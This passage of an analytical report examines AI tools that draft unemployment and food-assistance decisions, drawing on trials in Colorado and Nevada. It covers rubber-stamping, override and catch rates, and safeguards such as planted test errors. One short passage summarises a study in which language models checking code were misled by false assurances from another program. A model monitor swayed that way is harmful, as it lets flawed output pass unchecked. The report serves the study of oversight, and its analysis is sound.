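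The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claims that were already quick became a little quicker, because the draft helped adjudicators confirm that they had little left to ask. On complicated claims, adjudicators spent about as much time editing the draft as it had saved them. Questionnaires written with the tool averaged 4.3 questions, up from 3.8, but reviewers did not clearly prefer them.

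All eight adjudicators still called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had sent when the claims were live in 54% of comparisons, preferred the originals in 31%, and rated the rest equal. There were only 90 comparisons, so the preference might not hold up in a larger test. But questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial also beat the originals, by 56% to 26%, so the agency's everyday questionnaires had apparently been worse than its staff could produce.

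Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. Managers helped choose the participants, who may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. Conditions were also better than usual, since nobody had a backlog to clear and the software showed the relevant information in one place. People may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations. If the lack of a backlog accounted for much of the difference, the same people would probably write worse questions and review drafts less carefully under normal pressure.

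Officials did review the drafts during the trial. They used 22% unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest, and the reviewers strongly preferred the officials' versions to the model's raw drafts. Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias, but they did not plant any errors, so the trial did not measure a catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that officials correct. A list of questions is also fairly safe to draft. A bad question may waste a claimant's time, but she can still explain what happened, whereas a bad decision may leave her with no money.

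The agency's data could not leave its secure system, so the researchers trained a small and now old model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on 46,000 examples that drew on the work of experienced adjudicators. A current model would probably produce drafts that need less editing, and could save more than four seconds. But an adjudicator would still have to read the claim to judge whether the questions were the right ones, and that reading would take just as long.

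Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful when claims surge and an agency has to hire inexperienced staff. Two of the adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they might have missed. These two wrote weaker questionnaires than their colleagues without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are not much evidence, though it makes sense that weaker or newer adjudicators would gain more. They are also less likely to notice what the model has missed, and would have less time to look for it during a surge.

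### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada plans to give a model the more consequential job of drafting the decision itself. Its unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), signed a contract with Google in 2024 for a tool to help the referees who decide appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* puts the total price at $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026.

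The referee still holds the hearing, where both sides testify and present documents. The tool then reads the transcript and the evidence, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. According to Gizmodo, a referee who agrees signs the draft and issues it. A referee who disagrees revises it, and the agency investigates why the two decisions differed. Claimants do not have to consent to the tool's use.

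When DETR tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in a case. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The omissions were more worrying than the wrong citations, because a referee would notice them only by remembering the documents from the hearing.

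The contract required a 90% success rate, measured as the share of the tool's decisions that state workers judged correct. The state wanted the true rate to be a bit higher. The difficulty of reaching 90% depends on the mix of appeals. If referees normally upheld the original decision in 70% of cases, a program that upheld every decision without reading the appeal would score 70%. The target also gives wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equal weight. If the state workers read the tool's draft before deciding for themselves, they may have marked some wrong decisions as correct.

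It is unclear when the tool came into use. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, in May 2025, the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, spoke as though referees already relied on it. The state estimated then that the process had become four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a technology award, claims that the tool cut the time to reach a decision by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the agency was still planning to introduce it "in the coming weeks", so the earlier figures may come from tests or limited use.

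The award entry also names the Department of Justice as the outside body that confirmed the improvement, although the Department of Labor sets the deadlines for unemployment appeals. That may be a slip, but it is some reason to doubt the 75% figure.

In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll treats the tool as already in use. Neither he nor the agency gives results from live appeals, such as how often referees change a draft or how many decisions are wrong. So in late 2026, the state's claims about the tool's performance are still based on testing and its own estimates.

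### How much time can careful review save?

In March 2026 the agency estimated that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add another 10 to 30 minutes. It estimated that the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* gives an average of three hours without it.

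| Time without the tool | Draft plus 10 minutes of review | Draft plus 30 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes slower | 25 minutes slower |
| 15 minutes | No difference | 20 minutes slower |
| 1 hour | Saves 45 minutes | Saves 25 minutes |
| 3 hours | Saves 2 hours 45 minutes | Saves 2 hours 25 minutes |

If the tool prepares its drafts overnight, the referee does not have to wait for them and each result improves by five minutes. Even then, the tool saves no time on the ten-minute case unless the referee spends less than ten minutes on review, which is below the agency's own minimum. An agency could avoid this problem by letting referees write the short decisions themselves and using the tool only for long ones.

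The apparently large time savings on long cases depend on the referee not reading the whole transcript. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At ordinary speaking speed, that is about 45,000 words, which would take roughly three hours to read. A referee who reviews the draft in thirty minutes therefore has to rely on her notes and memory to judge whether it is faithful to what the witnesses said.

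Stanfield answers that referees know what to look for because they took part in the hearing. That helps, but a referee has up to 30 days to issue a decision and may hear many other appeals in the meantime. If a worker said four hours into the hearing that she had texted her supervisor, the referee may have forgotten it by the time they read a draft that leaves it out.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the time savings the state wants are possible only if the review is "very cursory". That is true of short cases but a bit too strong for long ones. Part of a referee's three hours goes into finding the right law and typing the decision. Checking a citation is faster than finding one, so she might save an hour and still read the transcript, but she could not cut three hours to fifteen minutes.

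The agency's estimate of review time has also risen, from the three to five minutes of checking that Stanfield described in May 2025 to the 10 to 30 minutes that a spokesperson gave in 2026. The longer estimate is more realistic, and testing may have persuaded the agency that referees needed the time. But the estimate could shrink again if appeals pile up. In two hours, a referee can review four drafts at 30 minutes each or 30 drafts at four minutes each, and a manager with thousands of people waiting would be tempted by the faster pace.

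Rejecting a draft is also much more work than accepting it. A referee who concludes after half an hour that the draft is wrong may have to spend three hours rewriting the decision, and the agency will then look into the disagreement. Investigating is sensible because it could reveal a fault that affects other cases, but it also gives a tired referee a reason to let a doubtful draft pass, particularly if she expects to have to justify herself. Driscoll writes that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck". State senator Skip Daly worries about a slower change: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

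### What waiting does to claimants

Careful review also takes time, and the wait can harm claimants. During the pandemic, Nevada's unemployment claims rose from a normal 20,000 a week to 200,000, and its appeals backlog reached more than 40,000 cases. People entitled to benefits could not pay for rent or food while they waited. Magesh and colleagues cite an extreme example from another programme. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals to end, and an estimated 7% died before then.

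Quick review is much easier to justify for approvals than for denials. If a tool's drafts are right nine times out of ten, a long review only makes most claimants wait longer, so it could make sense to accept a few more errors in exchange for much faster payment. Signing an approval quickly ends the claimant's wait. But someone wrongly denied in a hasty review has to start another appeal, and after a referee's decision that appeal may go to a court that defers to the referee on the facts.

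Overloaded officials also make many mistakes without a model. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation programme contained errors. They also describe "benefits roulette", where the outcome may depend more on who decides a claim than on its facts. In an office that has no time for careful work, the alternative to skimming a model's draft may be writing a decision in a hurry. Colorado compared raw drafts with the questionnaires it had originally sent, and the results suggest that the model's draft could be better than hurried work, at least when the model only has to draft questions.

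That counts in the tool's favour, but hurried review is also the least likely to reveal a mistake that the model repeats in every draft.

Nevada had cleared most of its appeals backlog before the tool launched, which weakens the argument that an emergency justified it. Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that the agency had already reduced the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000, while Driscoll puts it at over 10,000 that summer. Stanfield has since argued that the tool will prepare the state for the next crisis. It may, but a test on old appeals with nobody waiting cannot show how referees would review drafts during a crisis.

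### Why wrongful denials cost a state less

SNAP agencies have a financial reason to hurry some checks more than others. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but starting in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, states with payment error rates of at least 6% will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of that cost.

The threshold makes small differences in error rates very expensive. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9%, but at least $100 million at 6%. At the highest charge, it would owe $300 million. If that state could buy error-detection software for about $1 million, as Nevada did, the purchase would be worthwhile even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing the rate below 6%.

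Wrongful denials do not count towards the payment error rate. The government measures them separately, and the new charges do not depend on them.

Suppose an official has to sign thirty drafts by the end of the day, fifteen approvals and fifteen denials, but has time to check only ten. Unlike a wrong denial, a wrong approval could raise the state's error rate. If her supervisor mainly cares about that rate, she will spend her time on the approvals and sign the denials almost without reading them. This is the opposite of the approve-only design, which saves human attention for the denials.

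Officials can also protect the rate by asking for more documents. Kevin Thompson, who runs a financial firm, told Blake that stricter verification could reduce spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify.

The charges have not yet started, so this is a prediction based on the incentives rather than a measured effect. The incentives could also help some claimants. Underpayments count towards the error rate, so a state has a reason to find a tenant who receives too little because a clerk entered her rent incorrectly. A tool like Michigan's MiCARA could help her if the state sets it to look for underpayments as well as overpayments.

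### Polish job centres and an American insurer

Officials may rarely overrule software when their whole organisation discourages it, as Poland's job centres show. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It was a simple scoring system and used no language model. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from these scores.

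*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of unemployed people were profiled into a group that could not join most job programmes, and that they had no right to appeal. Clerks could change a profile they disagreed with, but reportedly did so in well under 1% of cases.

The usual explanations are that clerks had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and believed the software was objective. The rules also made a profile hard to change, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). *How context matters* (2025), a study of how Polish caseworkers supervised the algorithm, argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It found that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all shaped what staff did.

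The policy behind the system left clerks little room to disagree with its profiles. Job programmes were scarce, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people in Poland received any such help. The labour ministry introduced profiling partly to regain control over who got it, since local staff had been choosing among a very large group of eligible people. A clerk who moved someone to a better profile was working against that purpose, and she could not increase the number of training places. A course on automation bias would have done little to change these constraints. Poland eventually abandoned profiling after its Constitutional Tribunal found that the way the government had introduced it breached data protection standards.

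In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied using the company's software. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the doctors must have been signing denials without opening the files. Driscoll cites the figure as a warning to Nevada.

Cigna objected to the report, saying that the software did not use AI and only compared diagnosis codes with the codes for tests and procedures. It added that the checks took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. If Cigna described the software correctly, the doctors may have had little to examine, because a fixed rule had already settled each claim. Their signatures still added no protection against a mistake in the rule, and a patient whose claim failed could be left with the bill.

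The 1.2-second example is useful mainly because the company recorded how long its reviewers took. Nobody has proposed that pace for unemployment appeals. If an office's records show that officials routinely sign fifty-page cases in under a minute, the office can tell from that alone that they are not reading them. Longer times are harder to interpret, since an official may leave a file open while she answers the phone.

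### How to read an override rate

Agencies often check for rubber-stamping by looking at the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. This rate is easy to calculate, but it can be badly misleading because counting only outright rejections misses the edits officials make. Polish clerks changed well under 1% of profiles, and Colorado's adjudicators discarded just 1% of the model's drafts. But the Colorado adjudicators also edited about three-quarters of the drafts, and blind reviewers thought the edits improved them.

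Counting overrides can also miss disagreement that staff act on before the software assigns a profile. The Polish staff who could change a profile also conducted the interviews that produced it. A clerk who thought someone deserved more help could have recorded an ambiguous answer in the way that led to a better score. The software would then have assigned the profile she wanted, so she would have had no reason to override it.

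The bigger problem is that a low rejection rate may mean either that few drafts are wrong or that officials do not notice the wrong ones. The three offices in this table are invented, and each handles 1,000 drafts.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts that officials reject | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Correct drafts that officials reject | 10 | 10 | 95 |
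| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts that officials sign | 4 | 134 | 45 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B signs more than thirty times as many wrong drafts. Office A has an excellent tool and attentive staff, so accepting 97.4% of drafts doesn't mean they are rubber-stamping. Office C's officials reject one draft in ten more or less at random, which makes them seem the most independent of the three but does little for claimants with wrong drafts and harms many of those with correct ones.

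Requiring officials to reject some minimum share of drafts would be a mistake for the same reason. They could reach a target of 5% by sending back correct drafts when they are less busy. A maximum would be worse, because an official who had reached it would have to sign the next draft even if she knew it was wrong.

How the rejection rate changes can be more informative than its level. If a software update makes many more drafts wrong and officials still reject 2.6%, they are probably not noticing the new errors. The SNAP suggestion trial suggests this can happen, since caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. An agency can also compare officials who receive a similar mix of cases. If one rejects 12% of drafts and another 0.2%, the outcome of a doubtful claim depends heavily on who reviews it, though the comparison alone can't show which official is right.

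To tell Office A from Office B, an agency has to know how many of its drafts were wrong before review. It cannot get that number from its override records, because they count a wrong draft as a success if an official signed it.

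## How many wrong decisions can follow from one model error?

An agency that knows how many of its drafts are wrong can estimate how many wrong decisions will follow. Suppose it handles N cases and the model gets a share e of the drafts wrong. Officials correct a share c of those wrong drafts, which is the catch rate. They also overrule some correct drafts by mistake, and h is the share of correct drafts that end in a wrong decision. Then:

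wrong decisions = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h]

The first part of the sum is the wrong drafts that officials sign, and the second is the correct drafts that they spoil.

### A better total can hide a worse problem

The SNAP suggestion trial provides figures for c and h, but they are only illustrative because they come from four easy questions and from caseworkers who do not decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers got 75% of these questions right on their own, 85.4% with a correct suggestion and 29.7% with a wrong one. If officials performed the same way on 10,000 claims, using a model that gets one draft in ten wrong, e would be 10%, c would be 29.7% and h would be 14.6%.

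| Cases | Wrong decisions without drafts | Wrong decisions with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a wrong draft | 250 | 703 |
| 9,000 with a correct draft | 2,250 | 1,314 |
| All 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,017 |

The tool prevents nearly 500 wrong decisions overall. But among the 1,000 claimants with a wrong draft, errors almost triple.

On these figures, the tool lowers the total as long as fewer than about 19% of its drafts are wrong. The limit is higher for work that people find difficult. Based on the trial's results, it is about 44% for medium questions and about 83% for hard ones, because caseworkers without help got 78% of the hard questions wrong. An agency whose staff are struggling could therefore buy a very poor tool and still lower its total.

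The calculation assumes that cases with wrong drafts are no harder than the rest. Models often fail on cases that people also find hard, so the tool may add fewer errors than the table suggests. On the trial's hard questions, a wrong suggestion would raise errors only from 776 to 868 per 1,000 cases. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the model improves, which may not hold over months of routine work.

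If officials signed every draft unread, both c and h would be zero, and by the formula the agency would make 1,000 wrong decisions instead of 2,017. With the trial's figures, review reduces the total only if the model gets more than about a third of its drafts wrong. Below that rate, officials introduce more errors than they correct.

That result depends heavily on h, the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil, which is probably much lower in a benefit office. The caseworkers had to choose among several answers to unfamiliar questions, whereas an official who agrees with a draft only has to sign it. If officials spoiled 1% of correct drafts and caught the same share of wrong ones as the caseworkers did, review would reduce the total number of wrong decisions for any model that is wrong more than about 3% of the time. An agency should measure both rates before it decides how much review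 is worth.

Even if signing everything produced fewer errors, all 1,000 of them would come from the model. If many of those errors have the same cause, the same kinds of claimant will keep losing.

### Scattered and shared errors

Officials make many mistakes, but different officials tend to make different ones. Some of the best evidence comes from a federal pilot in five states in 1997 and 1998, in which investigators re-examined about 2,900 unemployment insurance denials and interviewed claimants and employers. In *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, Woodbury and Vroman (2001) checked whether wrongful denials were associated with claimants' age, sex, ethnicity, schooling or usual wage. For denials based on how a job ended or whether the claimant was available for work, they found almost no pattern and concluded that the errors were largely random.

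Errors in denials for insufficient earnings were less random. These denials were much more likely to be wrong if the claimant had earned wages in more than one state, which requires two agencies to coordinate. The analysis could only detect patterns in characteristics that the investigators had recorded, so some errors that seemed random may also have had a common cause, such as an adjudicator who misunderstood a rule.

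Staff across whole offices can make the same mistake without a language model. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that federal audits found errors in 97% of California's denials for insufficient earnings in 2023. Nearly three-quarters of those errors involved mishandling a second test, which uses more recent wages if a claimant fails the first. Most did not change the outcome, because the claimant also failed the second test.

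The difference between scattered and shared errors is easiest to see over several decisions. Suppose 10,000 households have their food assistance reviewed every six months, and 703 receive a wrong decision each time. If these errors fall at random, a household has about a one in 40,000 chance of getting four wrong decisions in a row, so probably none of them would.

If the model instead always omits the medical travel deduction for the same 1,000 households, officials again miss 703 of the wrong drafts at each review. Even if every household has an independent chance each time of getting an official who notices the error, about 244 will receive a wrong decision at all four reviews. The number will be higher if the same officials keep making the same mistake. The agency makes the same number of wrong decisions in both cases, but a shared error can leave a household without the right benefit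 for two years.

The one advantage of shared errors is that an agency can fix them all at once. Woodbury and Vroman point out that an agency can't target random errors and can only reduce them by spending more on every decision. The harm a shared error does before the agency fixes it depends on how fast officials sign drafts and how long it takes someone to notice.

### Faster signatures, more people affected

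An official who spends 20 minutes on each file can sign 24 drafts in an eight-hour day, while one who spends two minutes can sign 240. Nevada's estimates of review time have ranged from 3 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold difference is plausible.

A rough estimate of how many people a defect reaches is:

people affected = drafts signed per day × share with the defect × days until detection

Suppose an office has 50 officials, and a defect makes 2% of drafts wrong for 60 working days before someone discovers it. The catch rates in this table are invented, but officials probably catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time.

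| | 20 minutes per draft | 2 minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts signed per day | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Drafts with the defect per day | 24 | 240 |
| Drafts with the defect in 60 days | 1,440 | 14,400 |
| Share that officials correct | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after 60 days | 288 | 12,960 |

The faster office reviews ten times as many drafts but makes 45 times as many wrong decisions, because its officials also miss more of the defects. The office could also take longer to discover the problem, since fewer officials would notice anything unusual.

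An office can keep up this pace only until it clears its backlog. After that, it can sign only as many drafts as there are new claims. Managers might then cut the staff from 50 to five and keep the two-minute reviews. The office would again handle 1,200 drafts a day, but officials would sign about 22 of the 24 wrong ones instead of about five.

The longer an agency takes to discover a defect, the more people are wrongly denied and the longer they wait, on average, for a correction. Suppose officials sign 24 wrong denials a day and the agency corrects all of them as soon as it discovers the defect. If discovery takes 60 working days, 1,440 people will have waited an average of 30 working days each, or 43,200 working days in total. If discovery takes 30 working days, 720 people will have waited an average of 15 working days each, or 10,800 in total, which is a quarter as much.

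Michigan's MiDAS system issued automatic fraud findings for about 22 months. If the findings were spread evenly over that time, stopping the system after two months would have spared roughly nine in ten of the people accused.

The estimate should also account for how easily the agency can undo the harm. A household underpaid by $20 a month can receive the missing money later and may be little worse off, but a late payment will not reverse an eviction. An agency should therefore consider how severe a defect's effects are as well as how many people it reaches.

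### What still limits the damage

Even if no official reads a draft, a defect can only affect people whose cases trigger it, and the number of wrong decisions can't exceed the number of claims. O'Rourke gives federal estimates of the denials in 2023 for reasons other than earnings or how a job ended, such as not looking for work. There were about 15,000 in New Hampshire and 267,000 in California. If a defect wrongly caused 2% of these denials, it would affect about 300 people a year in New Hampshire and 5,300 in California. The maximum would be higher if several states used the same faulty tool.

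Staffing also limits how far an error can spread, but much less when officials review drafts quickly. Nevada received 200,000 unemployment claims a week at the height of the pandemic. With a five-day week, an agency would need about 1,670 officials to review that many drafts at 20 minutes each, but only about 170 at two minutes each. An agency that could never hire 1,670 officials might be able to hire 170, and a defect could then spread as fast as claims arrived.

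Audits can stop a defect, though often slowly. The federal programme examines at least 150 denials of each type per state each year. A defect that caused 2% of them would appear about three times in a sample of 150, alongside perhaps 17 to 19 denials that were wrong for other reasons. An investigator might well fix those three cases without realising they had the same cause. The latest national results available when O'Rourke wrote in July 2025 were from 2023, although state investigators would have seen their own cases sooner.

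### Why appeals are a weak alarm

Appeals should reveal a defect faster than an annual audit, because a claimant can object as soon as she receives the decision. But she can do so only if she realises that the decision may be wrong and has the time and confidence to challenge it. In the 1990s pilot, most wrongly denied claimants did not appeal. This table shows the pilot's results beside newer federal figures that O'Rourke reports.

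| Reason for denial | Denials that were wrong, 2023 | Wrong denials the agency had already resolved, 2023 | Wrong denials that claimants appealed, 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient earnings | 11.3% | 13.1% | None |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 2.2% | About 28% |
| Other reasons, such as availability for work | 12.9% | 10.5% | Under 9% |

The first row is the most relevant to a model that misreads wages. In the pilot, 16% of the 901 denials for insufficient earnings were wrong, but claimants appealed only seven, and all seven of those denials were correct. Some claimants may have used a faster remedy, since a worker who notices a missing wage can ask the agency to recalculate. The agencies' own corrections reduced the error rate to about 11%. Even so, an agency that checked only its appeals would have seen no sign of the wrong denials.

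The pilot is old, and people may appeal more often now that they can do so online. But in a more recent case, Michigan's final review reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

Counting successful appeals is also an unreliable way to count mistakes. By the end of the pilot, claimants had won 50 appeals, all in two categories, but the investigators considered 30 of those denials correct. The appeal bodies may have heard new evidence or judged the same facts differently.

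The share of appeals that claimants win varies widely. State of Oregon's *5130* (2026) recorded 1,469 first-level decisions on claimants' unemployment appeals in March 2026, and claimants won 444 of them (30%). In Britain, claimants won 64% of appeals over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in the quarter covered by Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*.

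Yet tribunals had overturned only 3% of these initial decisions since April 2021, according to a British government answer from November 2026 in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Both figures can be right because few decisions reach a hearing. If claimants won 64% of hearings throughout that period, only about one initial decision in twenty reached one. Many of the rest were presumably correct, but the tribunal's results don't show how many.

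The 3% also leaves out cases that never reached a hearing because the government changed its decision. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) reports that this happened, in the claimant's favour, in 19% of appeals against initial decisions. These claimants avoid a hearing, but no tribunal examines what went wrong.

A claimant must normally ask the department to reconsider, and wait for its answer, before she can appeal. The median wait was 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 the previous October, according to figures a minister gave in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). With the same delay, an office that wrongly denied 24 claims a day would wrongly deny more than 1,300 other people before a typical early victim got an answer.

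Appeals can give little warning of a model error, as American private health insurance shows. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld the denial in 66% of those appeals. If wrongly denied patients appealed and won at those rates, 1,000 wrongful denials would lead to fewer than ten appeals and about three reversals. Those three cases might go to different reviewers, who would have little reason to suspect a common cause.

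Appeals may expose even fewer errors if the agency also uses a model to draft appeal decisions. If the same model overlooked the baker's asthma in the first decision, it could do so again when summarising his appeal hearing.

Officials who review drafts could report a model error much sooner. If each official has an independent 29.7% chance of correcting a particular error, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten affected drafts gets corrected. In an office with 24 such drafts a day, that would normally happen on the first morning. But the official may fix the draft without reporting the error, unaware that her colleagues have signed drafts containing it.

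## Which safeguards make review more than a signature?

An official can report a faulty draft only if she notices the fault, and many rules on human oversight depend on her noticing. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the required checking. The survey also found that these policies make flawed tools seem safe to adopt by requiring a check that doesn't work, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

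In the SNAP suggestion trial, caseworkers answered fewer than one in five questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, which supports the first point. But Colorado's adjudicators improved the drafts they edited, so review can work, at least for a fairly simple task with no queue. An agency can't tell from a policy document whether its own officials will do as well.

Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also think the most effective protection comes early, when an agency asks whether an algorithm suits the task and drops the idea if it doesn't.

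One difficulty with Green's remedy is that nobody can measure how officials work with a tool until some of them have used it. Ho and colleagues would get around this by letting agencies pilot the tool on a small number of claims, with a fallback if it fails, before the full duty to evaluate applies.

Ho and colleagues argue that this duty is part of due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh the claimant's interest against the government's, and to consider how likely a procedure is to wrongly deprive someone and how much extra safeguards would help. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say how likely a wrongful denial is. Courts have not yet required agencies to evaluate whole systems on this ground, so this is Ho and colleagues' view of what the law implies.

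The evaluation has to cover people and software together. In 1989 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried out software that told helpline staff which questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Federal auditors then pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund it without more testing. More recently, Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare SNAP renewals, and the average time to a decision went up. Officials thought poorly trained staff distrusted the bot and repeated its work.

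### Deciding before the draft appears

If an official reads the draft first, it shapes what she looks for in the file. An agency can instead have her read the file and record a provisional decision before she sees the draft. If her decision and the draft differ, she has to find out why. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to decide first reduces their over-reliance on AI.

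The SNAP trial suggests that having caseworkers decide before they see the model's draft would help most on easy questions. On those, most caseworkers would have had a correct answer to compare with bad advice, although some would still have changed it. On hard questions, most would have started with a wrong answer, but deciding first could still help, because a caseworker who disagrees with the draft knows that she needs to look something up.

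An official who decides independently has to read the whole file, which uses up most of the time the draft was supposed to save. An agency could require independent decisions only for denials, or for a random tenth of cases. If an independent decision takes 40 minutes and reviewing a draft takes 10, requiring one in every ten cases raises the average to 13 minutes. The other nine claimants get no direct protection, but the agency learns how often its officials would have decided differently from the model.

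### Links to the file and reasons for agreeing

A draft can link each factual statement to the passage that supports it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. Checking a page of legal reasoning may take an official as long as deciding the claim, so polished reasoning could increase her trust in the draft without leading her to review it more carefully.

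The link has to show enough context to reveal a misreading. If it opens only the figure $900, a draft that gets the mother's pay period wrong will still look correct. The full pay stub would reveal the error because its dates are two weeks apart. No link can support a statement that something is absent, such as "the baker gave no medical reason for quitting."

An agency might ask a second model to check such statements, but the results of *Trusting the Tool* suggest caution. The study gave language models computer code to inspect, along with notes from another program, some of them false. False assurances that the code contained a safety check swayed the models more than false alarms that a check was missing. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared in a repeat test. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's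 accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Checking a benefit file is a different task, but an agency could have the checking model compare each statement with the file separately instead of asking whether the whole draft looks right.

Where disagreeing with a draft takes more work than signing it, as in Nevada, requiring written reasons for agreement too would make the effort more equal. Officials should have to answer a specific question, because they can paste "I agree with the draft" without reading it. If they have to name the strongest evidence against the draft's outcome, they must at least open the file, unless they have a model answer for them.

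If each answer takes two minutes, an office that handles 1,200 drafts a day will spend 40 hours a day on answers, the work of five full-time officials. That is a lot of staff time for a safeguard whose effect on benefit decisions is unproven. It might be worth the time for denials only, where the reasons could also help a claimant to appeal.

### Planted errors

An agency can measure its catch rate, the share of flawed drafts that officials correct, by adding drafts with known errors to their queue. Suppose officials review 1,200 drafts a day, and 12 of those are test drafts made from closed cases, so that no claimant is waiting for the answer. Officials will have reviewed 100 test drafts in under two working weeks. If they correct 80 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

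At 20 minutes per draft, reviewing the fakes takes four hours of officials' time a day across the whole office, plus the time needed to prepare them. Establishing a catch rate for each official would take much longer, because someone who reviews 24 drafts a day would see a planted error only about once every four days. An official who caught 80% of 20 fakes could have a true catch rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the result would be a poor basis for disciplining them.

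The IRS has used a related method since 1988, when it set up a system of test calls to its helpline. Federal auditors had already been testing the helpline for a decade. Ho and colleagues report that the first audit, in 1978, used a small sample and found about 87% of answers correct. The auditors gradually improved their questions and sampling, and in 1987 they found that 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. The service may have got worse between the two audits, but an easy test can also make a service look better than it is.

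A benefits agency should plant errors that its model is likely to make and that officials find hard to see, such as a missing medical reason or a correct wage entered for the wrong pay period. Some officials will sign a planted denial, so the case system must stop it from producing a real notice.

Planted errors might also keep officials alert when a good model's real mistakes are rare, because an official who expects another test this week has more reason to keep looking. But the benefit disappears if staff learn to recognise the fakes, so the agency has to keep changing them.

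### Enough time to read

Review times and override rates are easy to monitor, but neither is enough on its own to tell whether officials are checking properly. A sudden change in either is a good reason to plant more errors or audit more files.

An official can meet a minimum review time without reading the draft. A caseload limit will probably work better because an official gains nothing by rushing if no more drafts will arrive that day. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers who review banned Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule". Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend dedicated staff with enough time and support to overturn AI decisions.

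The disadvantage of a caseload limit is that it keeps review slow when claims surge. If each official may review at most 24 drafts a day, an office of 50 can handle 1,200. If claims rise tenfold to 12,000 a day, 10,800 people a day will join the queue. The agency then has to hire staff, let people wait or find some decisions that don't need careful review.

### Approve-only authority in Wisconsin

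In late November 2020, Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a backlog of 65,348 people with 98,915 "holds" on their claims. A hold stops a claim while staff look into a question about eligibility. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *State of Wisconsin FY 2020-21 Single Audit* (2022) describes how the agency used a predictive model, built by Google and SpringML, to remove some of these holds.

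The contractor trained the model on past holds and on whether staff had removed them. For each new hold, the model predicted whether staff could remove it, with a confidence score. The agency compared the predictions with what its staff had done in November and set a minimum score. From January 2021, staff ran all outstanding holds through the model each week, decided in aggregate which ones to remove and estimated an overall error rate. Managers then approved the number of holds and the estimate.

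Any hold the model did not clear stayed in place for a person to examine, and the agency said it denied nobody because of the model's results. The agency also excluded claims under a new pandemic programme from the model because there was too little past data on them.

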